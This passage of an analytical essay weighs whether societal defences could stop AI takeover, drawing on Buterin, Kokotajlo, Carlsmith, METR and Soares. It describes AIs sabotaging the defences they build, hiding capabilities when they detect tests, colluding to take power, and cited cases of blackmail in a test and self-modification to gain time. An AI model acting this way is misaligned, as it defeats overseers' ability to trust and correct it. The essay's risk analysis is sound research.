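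A more serious objection comes from the advocates' own view. Kapoor and colleagues think that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. Defence also depends on organisations. A hospital may need months to approve and install an update, while an attacker may be one person who needs no approval. Epoch AI concluded that if the abilities of Mythos became widely available, people would probably have to repair software flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks. If organisations are as slow as Kapoor and colleagues believe, some won't repair them fast enough.

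oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the starting point. She thinks the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that the urgency of governance and of technical work on alignment can't be overstated. How much this damages the case for resilience depends on why AI would be abnormal. If it made attackers stronger very quickly, defences would be more urgent as well as harder to build in time.

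Defending some targets can also move attacks to others. When embassies were strengthened, attackers turned to diplomats outside the grounds. If a bank secures its network, criminals may attack a smaller bank instead. Fixing software that both banks use avoids this, and so does any defence that covers nearly all targets at once, as the German helmet law did for motorcycles.

The strength of the case also varies with the weapon. A company can often repair a software flaw in days, well within a lag of six to twelve months between the leading models and those anyone can download. Fitting better air filtration in most public buildings would take many years. If a leading model gave serious help with biological weapons and an open model matched it a year later, resilience would come too late. Safeguards and limits on capability would have to provide most of the protection in the meantime, although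 they are easier to get round.

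## AI systems that seek control and whether defences can stop them

Air filters and repaired software protect people no matter who is attacking, so they might also work against an AI that attacks on its own. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made this argument in July 2025 about *AI 2027*, the takeover scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. In the scenario's darker ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and builds superintelligent AIs that don't share its aims. The company and the US government trust them anyway. An AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world, kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors.

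Buterin expects superhuman AI to take longer than AI 2027 predicts, but for the sake of argument he accepted its story up to the point where the AI kills people. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong with his own comments, and other researchers added theirs below.

Buterin objected that the scenario gives all the new technology to one side. In it, cancer and ageing are curable by 2029, yet everyone's defences remain roughly as they are today. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

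### Disease, hacking and persuasion

Buterin would combine several measures against disease. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut airborne transmission fourfold. Tests that detect infection within hours might cut it threefold if infected people then stay at home, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Sensors that can recognise unknown viruses would also make it hard for a disease to spread around the world unnoticed.

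The multiplication is reasonable only if the measures are in use nearly everywhere. If they covered half of all transmission, the spread would fall by a factor of about 1.9, and measles would still spread quickly through a population without immunity. A reader called Viliam guessed that less than 1% of people would have prepared. Buterin concedes that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but replies that the scenario assumes far better technology.

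He doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly. He says it would be extremely dangerous, and that his measures don't cover some weapons, such as mosquito-sized drones. But he thinks an AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if the attack had a high chance of partly failing.

These defences work only if Consensus-1 does not control every authority in charge of physical security, cannot hack them all at once, and does not convince people that they don't need them. An AI could therefore use hacking and persuasion to get round the filters and sensors as well as to attack people directly.

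Buterin expects defenders of computer systems to win in the end, though most security professionals think attackers will always find a way in. If only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, they would do a lot of damage, but once everyone has such tools, developers can find the bugs before they release the software. He thinks the remaining bugs will mostly be in programs whose purpose is hard to specify or whose security nobody cares much about, and that systems that keep people alive fall into neither group. He also cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, but this is weak support because it comes from a survey by an AI research tool.

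Buterin adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This shows that the copies could write secure code, but people would still have to install it in every hospital and power station and be sure that the AI that wrote it was on their side.

He wants to counter persuasion with a more fragmented internet and an AI adviser on each person's own device, loyal only to that person. A superintelligent persuader would then face a human helped by a slightly less superintelligent analyst. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early example of such an adviser. He would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, because universal adoption would take too long.

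Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting before he had read the essay, asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis if defensive AI was supposed to stay ahead. This is only one case, but a fair one, since chatbots had reached a great many people before anyone had a remedy.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including biological weapons, and that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could put the countermeasures in place quickly enough. He also accepted that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one he had helped write.

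He doubted that such a rival would exist. He imagined the scenario's leading companies buying, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028. DeepCent might have AIs strong enough to check OpenBrain's, but those would be hostile too, and American leaders wouldn't trust them as advisers.

Working defences would not be enough either. Kokotajlo wrote that to stop Consensus-1 from winning, France would need both a power grid that resists hackers and the means to beat an army of robots and drones from the factories of the United States and China. Critics of the RAND report similarly distinguished extinction from loss of control, since filters that keep most people alive may still leave an AI in charge of them.

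Abram Demski, who researches AI alignment, thought it was a mistake to list biotechnology, hacking and persuasion as routes, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of. That amounts to putting a high probability on an unlisted route. The earlier strong attacker has three listed routes, each of which works nine times in ten once the capability exists. Closing all three lowers total risk from almost 20% to 18% if an unlisted route would also work nine times in ten, and to 2% if it would work one time in ten. Nobody has a way to measure how likely the unlisted route is to work.

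Demski's other objection applies even without an unknown weapon. In the scenario, AIs would design the filters, tests and secure software, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If one of these defences hindered a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

This kind of defence can look reliable and be worthless. Suppose the leading AI is hostile in 200 of 1,000 possible decades, and that it builds good defences when it is loyal and sabotages them when it isn't. The defences then work in 800 decades, so an inspector who tested them in a random decade would have an 80% chance of finding them sound. But people need protection from the AI only in the other 200 decades, when the defences never work, so closing routes this way has no marginal value.

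If another developer's AI builds the defences, their value depends on the chance that this AI is loyal given that the attacking AI is hostile. If that chance is 30%, the defences keep 30% of the value they would have with a fully reliable builder. Demski doubts that adding more companies would raise the chance much, since even hundreds of them would train AI with similar methods and data. AI judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes, which is some evidence for this view, though AI systems could share mistakes without sharing hostility.

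Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, thought sabotage would be risky for the AI because OpenBrain's staff might detect it. They could ask an early model for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had an excellent idea that the model had missed, this would be some evidence that the model was holding back, and the staff could train it to stop.

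Kokotajlo replied that an AI could spend heavily on defence projects and neglect the few that would work. He compared this to OpenAI, saying that outside experts could list the ten best ways for the company to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and quite plausibly it would be doing none of them. People don't conclude from this that OpenAI is evil, because they don't agree on what it should be doing.

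The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison understated a company's power over its own AI, which he likened to the US government and all of civil society putting pressure on OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would go differently if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but he was imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. Davidson thought the company was unlikely to make the effort. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether anyone with authority would look for sabotage, and less about whether it can be caught.

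Sabotage is also easier to hide in some defences than in others. An engineer can measure how many particles a filter removes without trusting its designer, but finding one deliberate flaw in a million lines of code is much harder, and an AI adviser is useful only if its user can trust it. Buterin's argument therefore seems strongest for defences against disease and weakest for defences against persuasion.

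Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep", meaning they protect potential victims, to ones that hunt down attackers, partly because a hostile AI could seize a universal surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo also prefers protecting potential victims where possible, but he notes that society deals with murder by catching murderers, since it can't put everyone in body armour. He thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy. That would remove the motive to seek control, which is common to every route.

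### A six-month lead

Kokotajlo thought a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose, because the stronger AI might think of something the defenders hadn't or undermine their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that.

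Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because rolling out broad physical infrastructure takes years and a takeover would too. Starting a three-year programme of installing filters six months late loses a sixth of the time.

Progress has sped up since they had this argument. Buterin wrote in 2025 that the length of the tasks AIs could complete alone was doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), based mostly on software tasks. At that rate, an AI with a six-month lead could handle tasks 3.2 times as long as a rival could, up from 1.8 times at the old rate. But workers don't install filters any faster, so the change helps Kokotajlo's case most where the contest depends on skill, as in hacking, and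 weakens Davidson's point about construction less.

Faster progress also weakens Buterin's argument, which he said becomes more compelling the longer superhuman AI takes. He extended the trend of task lengths doubling every seven months and got AIs that could work alone for the length of a human career in the mid-2030s. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach an 80,000-hour career in about three and a half years, in 2030. Trends like this may not last, but it is now riskier for defenders to rely on having until 2035.

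### Several competing developers

Davidson said that if defences can work, a world in which only one company makes its AI trustworthy looks much better, because that company's AI can protect everyone else. He took this as a reason not to merge AI development into a single project. Buterin worries that putting one AI in charge would leave no way to resist it if it turned out badly. Kokotajlo shares the worry about a single dominant AI, though he wants countries to regulate the technology jointly.

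Extra developers, like extra layers of defence, help only if they don't all fail together. If each of five companies has a 20% chance of building a trustworthy AI, the chance that at least one does is 67% if their outcomes are independent and 20% if they all succeed or fail together. In the second case, the four extra companies increase the number of powerful AIs without making a trustworthy one more likely.

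Finnveden feared that several hostile superintelligences would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make a deal with humans instead, since any one of them could expose the others. Humans can offer contracts that courts will enforce, whereas AIs plotting to break the law would have to rely on each other's promises, and Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win.

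Finnveden liked the idea of offering deals but thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if this would prevent a takeover. He also expected that beyond some level of AI ability, humans couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people couldn't enforce any deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them.

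Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would become competent enough to pursue useful deals, while humans might not. But he pointed out that only a few people need to agree to a payment, and that an AI with modest wants might not ask for much. Even if no deal happens, the possibility of betrayal gives a hostile AI some reason to hesitate.

### When closing a route changes whether the AI tries

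In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three conditions that must hold before an AI tries to take power against people's wishes, or goes rogue. It must be able to make plans, stick to them and consider plans that involve going rogue. It must care about results in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it. And it must prefer going rogue to its best alternative. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet the first two conditions, or come close, because customers want AIs that can carry out long projects. He is much less sure that AIs will meet the third.

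Carlsmith says the classic argument for AI takeover makes that last requirement easy to meet by imagining an AI that could take over the world very easily in many different ways. Such an AI has no reason to fear failure, and if it dislikes one method, such as killing people, it can use another. Even a mild preference for being in charge is then enough. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would be in this position if progress were extremely fast. He doesn't think it's obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world it arrived in, and some of them would be guarding against it.

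A weaker AI has more to consider before it tries to take control. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. She has to consider how much she would enjoy the money while on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

This can be turned into a simple rule. Let G be the value the AI puts on a successful takeover, after allowing for anything it dislikes about the method. Let F be the value it puts on a failed attempt, and S the value of carrying on working for people. It tries only if

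chance of success > (S − F) / (G − F)

Suppose G is 100, F is 0 and S is 60, so the AI tries to take control only if its chance of success is above 60%. In the running example, an AI that can use routes A, B and D together has a 79% chance once the capability exists, so it tries. Closing A lowers the chance to 58%, so the AI stays at work. Total risk falls from 15.8% to zero, although B and D are still open. The gain formula gives a fall of only 4.2 points because it assumes that the AI tries whatever its chances.

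Closing A does not deter the strong AI, because its chance of success falls only from 99.9% to 99%. Total risk therefore falls by the 0.18 points that the formula gives. Even with two of its three routes closed, the AI would have a 90% chance and would still try.

Nobody knows an AI's threshold, so the table treats it as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. An AI with a 79% chance of success therefore has a 79% chance of trying.

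| AI | Chance of success before and after closing A | Gain if it always tries | Gain if it weighs its chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 11.5%, then 6.9% | 0.93 points | 0.17 points |
| Running example | 79%, then 58% | 4.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Strong | 99.9%, then 99% | 0.18 points | 0.36 points |

For the medium-strength AI, closing route A removes 46% of the risk if the AI weighs its chances and 27% if it always tries. This supports Buterin's hope that likely failure would deter an AI, but only for an AI that isn't already almost sure to win. The weak AI seldom tries, so there is little risk to remove.

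Defenders can also raise the threshold. If the AI in the running example valued its ordinary work at 80 instead of 60, it would need a chance of success above 80% and wouldn't try even with all three routes open. Carlsmith calls limiting what an AI can do "option control" and shaping what it wants "motivation control". He thinks people have focused too much on perfect versions of each, whereas ordinary crime prevention combines imperfect versions of both. The two can help each other. An AI with a strong aversion to killing has no use for a biological weapon, so a good defence against persuasion might leave it with no route it was willing to take.

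Limiting a superintelligence's options would probably take a lot of work by other AIs almost as capable, and Carlsmith notes that those AIs might join it. He suggests relying partly on AIs that don't pursue goals or that care only about short tasks, and on tools whose workings people can check for themselves.

Deterrence also fails if the AI misjudges its chances. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that training could give models a tendency to seek power that serves no further goal. Such a model might be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether a hack helps a larger plan, so it could take dangerous steps towards a takeover that had no plausible chance of succeeding. Closing a route would still block whatever the model tried there, but it wouldn't discourage the model from trying. Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than the danger from AIs that calculate well,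 and so wants more work on option control. Most of the harm would probably come from smaller disasters along the way, which an estimate of takeover risk leaves out.

### Low risk because the models can't do it yet

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Its reasons are that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit many kinds of harm.

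Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

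The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

On this assessment, nearly all the safety comes from models being unable to take over, so every route opens once they gain that ability. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being able to take over, a 30% chance of wanting to, and safeguards that would fail half the time. The risk is 0.3%. If a later model certainly has the ability and nothing else changes, the risk is 15%, fifty times higher. If its developer had first cut the chance of it wanting to take over to 3% and the chance of the safeguards failing to 5%, the risk would be 0.15%, half that of the earlier model.

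The precondition is already weakening. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, Anthropic raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy to measure the models' improvement. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, and adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will handle tasks about ten times as long a year from now.

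Another problem is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. METR (2026) raised this in March as a possible weakness in Anthropic's evidence that an earlier model was well aligned, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, that weakens the evidence about its motives. If it also hid its capabilities in those tests, the evidence about them would fail too, and METR's agreement depends mostly on that evidence.

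## Judging arguments that refute the routes one at a time

METR's reviewers based their judgement on an ability that every route to takeover needs. Sceptics more often argue about one route at a time, as titotal did with diamond nanomachines and RAND did with nuclear war. Refuting one route can lower the chances of the remaining routes, whereas defending against it normally doesn't.

Suppose an AI could take control by three routes, and all three would be much easier if it had a general advantage over human defences. The odds that it will have this advantage are even. With it, each route works with probability 0.8, and without it with probability 0.1, so each route starts at

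(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45

Now someone shows that the first route would fail, for a reason that bears on the advantage. Failure was 20% likely with the advantage and 90% likely without it, so

chance of the advantage = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

The chance of each of the other two routes drops from 45% to 23%. If someone refutes a second route in the same way, the chance of the advantage falls to 5% and the chance of the last route falls to 13%.

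A defender who closes the first route with a specific defence leaves the other two at 45%, because installing a filter is no evidence about how capable the attacker is. (A defence that holds against a serious attempt is some evidence, since it works as a test of the attacker.)

| What happens to the first route | Chance of the advantage | Chance of each remaining route | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
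| Nothing | 50% | 45% | 63% |
| A specific defence closes it | 50% | 45% | 57.5% |
| Someone refutes it for a reason unrelated to the advantage | 50% | 45% | 57.5% |
| Someone refutes it with a finding twice as likely without the advantage | 33% | 33% | 45% |
| Someone refutes it with a finding 4.5 times as likely without the advantage | 18% | 23% | 33% |

So the reason a route fails matters more than the fact that it fails. If the chemistry of diamond rules out diamond machines, they won't work however clever the AI is, and the other routes remain as plausible as before. If they won't work because new technology takes decades of slow experiments that intelligence can't replace, that counts against every route that needs new technology. It is still only weak evidence against hacking or persuasion, which need no laboratory. titotal's readers disagreed about how much they had learned from the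 diamond case, and I suspect much of the disagreement was over which of these reasons he had established.

It also matters how the refuter picked the route. Suppose a sceptic privately checks all three routes and publishes one that fails. Even with the advantage, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three fails, so the refutation is less surprising. The probability of each of the other two routes then falls only to 39%, rather than 23%. Refuting the route that believers themselves consider strongest should change people's estimates more than refuting the easiest target.

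People with different starting beliefs will also react differently to the same finding. Someone who was 99% sure of the advantage is still 96% sure after the first refutation in the bottom row, and their estimate for the remaining routes falls only from 79% to 77%. After three such refutations, though, they should be only about 52% sure of the advantage. It can therefore be reasonable to change one's mind very little after one refutation, but not after a long run of good ones.

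### "There are other routes"

People who answer a refutation this way use the reply to argue both that the total risk is high and that closing any one route is pointless, but each claim counts against the other.

Ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance of succeeding, carry a total risk of about 40%. Closing one lowers that total by 3.2 percentage points, which is well worth doing. If the routes always succeed together, closing one doesn't reduce the total risk, but that risk is only 5%. The effect is similar when an attacker has a single attempt and can switch routes, because the total risk is then only that of their best route.

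Anyone who makes both claims therefore has to explain how the routes are related. One consistent explanation is that the routes are independent but so likely that catastrophe is nearly certain. For example, ten routes at 30% each give a total of 97%, and closing one leaves 96%. Another is that the routes share a precondition that is very likely to arise, after which almost any route works. Someone who gives the second explanation should argue for the precondition rather than add routes to the list.

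Someone who answers a refutation with "there are other routes" also needs up-to-date numbers for those routes. In the example, answering the first refutation with "there are still two routes at 45%" skips the step in which those routes fell to 23%.

When a route is refuted, people sometimes change the catastrophe as well as the route. *Varieties of Doom* describes AI doom as layers of outcomes, from people feeling useless beside machines to a new species of machines wiping them out. Someone who stops believing in one layer moves their anxiety to the one before. According to the essay, this is much of the reason discussion fails to change minds. That is one writer's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits a familiar pattern. Moving from extinction to loss of control can be justified, as it was in the criticism of RAND, but loss of control is a new claim that needs its own probability.

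### Soares's case that ruin is disjunctive

The best-known argument that ruin has many routes comes from Nate Soares, posting as So8res, and it isn't about weapons. He was answering people who thought he was predicting a narrow and unlikely disaster, and he listed things that all have to go right for humanity to survive. A leading organisation needs a workable plan for using advanced AI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers need to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and it mustn't leak the technology. On this view, each failure is a route to ruin, which is why he put the chance of ruin from misalignment above 90%.

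Soares admitted that the problems on his list are correlated, because a civilisation able to solve one is more likely to solve the others. He concluded that adding problems could never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

Suppose humanity survives only if ten things all go right, and each has a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance of survival is 2.8%. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to get everything right, and that otherwise each thing independently goes right two times in three. Each still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of survival rises to 11.6%. With twenty things, it is 0.08% in the first case and 10% in the second. However many things must go right, the chance of survival in the second case can't fall below the 10% chance of competence, just as the total risk from A,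 B and D had a ceiling.

Soares also says that the one variable he knows of that could defeat his whole argument is whether humanity will quickly become much more competent about advanced AI than it seems to be about everything else. His evidence that it won't is mainly the US government's response to COVID, which included banning private tests. I find this evidence thin, because one bad response is a small sample, and the officials who restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China may be a better guide to how governments will treat AI than those who handled mask policy. But he has at least identified the question to argue about. In the calculation, seeing one item go right raises the chance of competence only from 10% to 14%, because a muddling civilisation also gets most single items right. Seeing five go right raises it to 46%.

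A commenter, RAB, objected that Soares had left out ways things could go well, such as a warning shot followed by a huge effort, a slow takeoff or a longer wait for advanced AI. The objection is partly unfair, since Soares does discuss warning shots and calls that hope wishful thinking. The rest of it stands, because he mostly states what has to go right and doesn't argue for each item.

titotal's comment went deeper. Soares's list silently assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, with a probability near 100%, and titotal thought the real probability was quite low. He added that an AI could do things we don't want without causing extinction.

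Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, defended the missing premise. He argued that evolution never selected human brains for science, so it should be possible to do far better than they do, and pointed out that most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. His strongest example was the game of Go. Only a year passed between the first time a program beat a human professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. After about 72 hours of playing against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed what humans had learned in 2,500 years of play.

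This is an argument for the shared advantage, and it explains why refuting single routes doesn't persuade people like Bensinger. Someone who expects AlphaGo Zero to win because the program is strong doesn't need to know which moves it will play, and won't change their mind on hearing that one opening loses. They will look for evidence about its strength.

Go is an imperfect guide to taking over the world. A program can easily play millions of games against itself with perfect knowledge of the rules and the position, and nobody can practise a takeover that way. Bensinger called the example a strong hint and not a proof, which seems about right for tasks that resemble games. It is a weaker hint for tasks that depend on slow experiments or on what other people secretly intend.

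### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares expected readers to accuse him of the reverse of the multiple stage fallacy, which his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had named. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance of passing each. Yudkowsky noted in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of winning, while Trump's chance on prediction markets was 74%.

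Yudkowsky thinks this kind of estimate goes wrong in three ways:

- People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages going through. A candidate who has won four surprising contests is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the later stages should look easier.
- They forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, or to skip it.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

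The last error works just as well in the other direction. Twenty steps at 90% each give 12%, and twenty independent routes at 10% each give 88%. A sceptic can list steps and a pessimist can list routes, and each will reach the answer they wanted with numbers that look modest one by one. (The unpacking effect pushes the pessimist's readers the same way.)

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. He also didn't think he had missed any serious alternative path. He granted that it's hard to feel properly surprised by events you have only imagined, and that the many "other" categories in his first version together gave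 a 75% chance of failure.

He also defended the method, which businesses use to estimate how many visitors will become customers. He thinks it does much better there than a single guess, and he added that two bad examples don't show how often it fails. Other readers disliked the name because multiplying conditional probabilities isn't a fallacy, and one recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project did it all the time. A later wiki entry, *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, more cautiously calls it a "purported" fallacy.

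I think the critics are right about the method and Yudkowsky about the inputs. Silver's forecast isn't good evidence either way, because things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. It's more useful to check whether the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier stages having happened.

A recent estimate of AI risk shows how much this can matter. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% (he considers even that insanely high). He multiplied five probabilities:

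0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

These are the chances that people build superintelligent agents, that ordinary training fails to make them safe, that better methods fail as well, that people don't shut the AIs down after a near miss, and that the AIs can then defeat humanity. He knew about the fallacy and said he had conditioned each chance on the earlier stages.

*Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an alignment researcher, argues that he didn't condition enough on the failure of earlier stages. Some of his reasons for hope at the third stage, such as training the AI's drives with rewards, had already been assumed to fail at the second. The reply also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out, including one rogue AI among many loyal ones and people gradually losing influence to machines. Bentham's Bulldog had counted misuse separately, at 8%.

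The criticism has force, and an example shows how it changes the estimate. Suppose that the failure of ordinary training cuts the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, and that the failure of both cuts the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 30%. The risk then rises from 2.6% to 9%, which is more than three times as high but still far below Soares's 90%. For five stages to give a total above 90%, each would need a probability of about 98%, unless the omitted routes account for most of the risk. Someone who holds Soares's view should be willing to defend the 98% figures or say which omitted routes make up the difference.

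The reply also includes an example of the opposite mistake. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because that sounds reasonable, ends up with a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

Suppose a pessimist has answered every refutation by pointing to another route. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think the problem is worse than stubbornness. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing AI systems, not for Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They say Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no such theory, and that its defenders instead explain each new observation after the fact.

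Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, in situations far from anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. The book's online appendix lists six bad episodes as signs of "alien drives", including a model that blackmailed people in a test and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and distinctly human. To the objection that AIs may only be acting nice, they reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

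In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers that essay point by point. The most important answer is that no known model could survive on its own or take over, so none would gain anything by trying. As in Carlsmith's account of when an AI goes rogue, an AI with almost no chance of success would behave well whether or not it wanted to be in charge. S.K. also thinks some of AIs' odd behaviour really is alien, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. S.K. adds that if AIs do have human drives, making them safe might be no easier than keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis would have been.

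The first answer is a good one, but it means that today's models can't justify great confidence in the pessimists' view. If weak models would behave well under either theory, their good behaviour isn't evidence for or against the pessimists. The cookie comparison doesn't settle the question, because we know from long experience that colleagues seldom poison one another, and we have no such record for superintelligent AIs. An idea that can't be tested yet may still be true, but a probability above 90% needs strong evidence from somewhere.

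They also can't count bad behaviour as support and ignore good behaviour. Suppose the chance of seeing at least one alarming episode in a generation of models is 90% if the alien-drives theory is true and 60% if its rival is. Seeing one then multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 1.5, and seeing none divides them by four.

The reply to Bentham's Bulldog comes closest to what Barnett and colleagues complain about, because its author writes that they would not believe current models are aligned even if every check came back clean. But the reply also predicts that models will make small grabs for resources and avoid shutdown in local ways, and gives the example of an "AI Scientist" system that altered its own environment to get more time. It predicts that the first thoughts of takeover will sound benevolent, as when a model decides it must reach more people to help them. If models with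 far more freedom and skill did less of this over the years, believers in the theory should lower their estimates.

The optimists' argument also depends on a prediction about systems nobody has built. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make superintelligent AI safe by finding and fixing faults in version after version, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. They also expect a long middle stage in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fixes made before the dangerous point to fail after it. During the middle stage, someone could check whether faults fixed in one generation stay fixed in more capable ones, especially when a model has a real opportunity to misbehave and doesn't suspect a test. The results would favour Barnett and colleagues if the faults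 stayed fixed, and the pessimists if they returned in subtler forms.

### What would count against the shared advantage

The pessimists' case depends mostly on the AI's advantage, which none of this addresses. Arguing about whether an AI would use nanomachines or a virus won't settle whether it would have that advantage, but the following evidence could.

One kind of evidence would come from uneven contests. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap in skill. Researchers could similarly have a strong AI model attack a simulated network or company whose defenders have a weaker model but more time, money or staff. If modest extra resources made up for a large gap in ability, and kept doing so as the gap widened, the advantage of greater ability would be smaller than Bensinger thinks. If no realistic amount of extra resources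 helped, it would be larger. The results would also bear directly on the dispute between Buterin and Kokotajlo.

Another kind would come from physical research. Suppose 70% of the 60 years that titotal guessed tiny diamond factories would take is spent waiting for experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 42 years, unless it could get by with fewer experiments or run many in parallel. Laboratories can measure whether AI reduces the number of rounds of experiments in chemistry or biology. If it doesn't, all the routes that need new technology become less likely at the same time.

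Soares's precondition is about people, so testing it requires different evidence. It would count against him if a government or company spotted a serious AI problem early, made a real sacrifice to deal with it and got the technical answer right, particularly if others did the same. Anthropic's training delay is weak evidence of this kind. The company made a sacrifice before any incident, but the forecasters estimate that it gained only days.

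Such evidence is most useful when both sides write down in advance how likely they think each result is. Otherwise either side can decide afterwards that it expected the result.

### Questions to put to either side

To someone who has refuted a route:

- Would the route still have failed if the AI had a large general advantage over people?
- Did you pick this route because believers think it is the strongest, or because it was the easiest to refute?
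- Which of the remaining routes fail for the same reason?

To someone who replies that there are other routes:

- What probability did you give those routes before the refutation, and what do you give them now?
- Do they depend on the same thing, and if so, how likely is that thing?
- What could happen in the next two years that would halve your estimate of it?

To both:

- Would your answer change much if you had listed half as many steps or routes?
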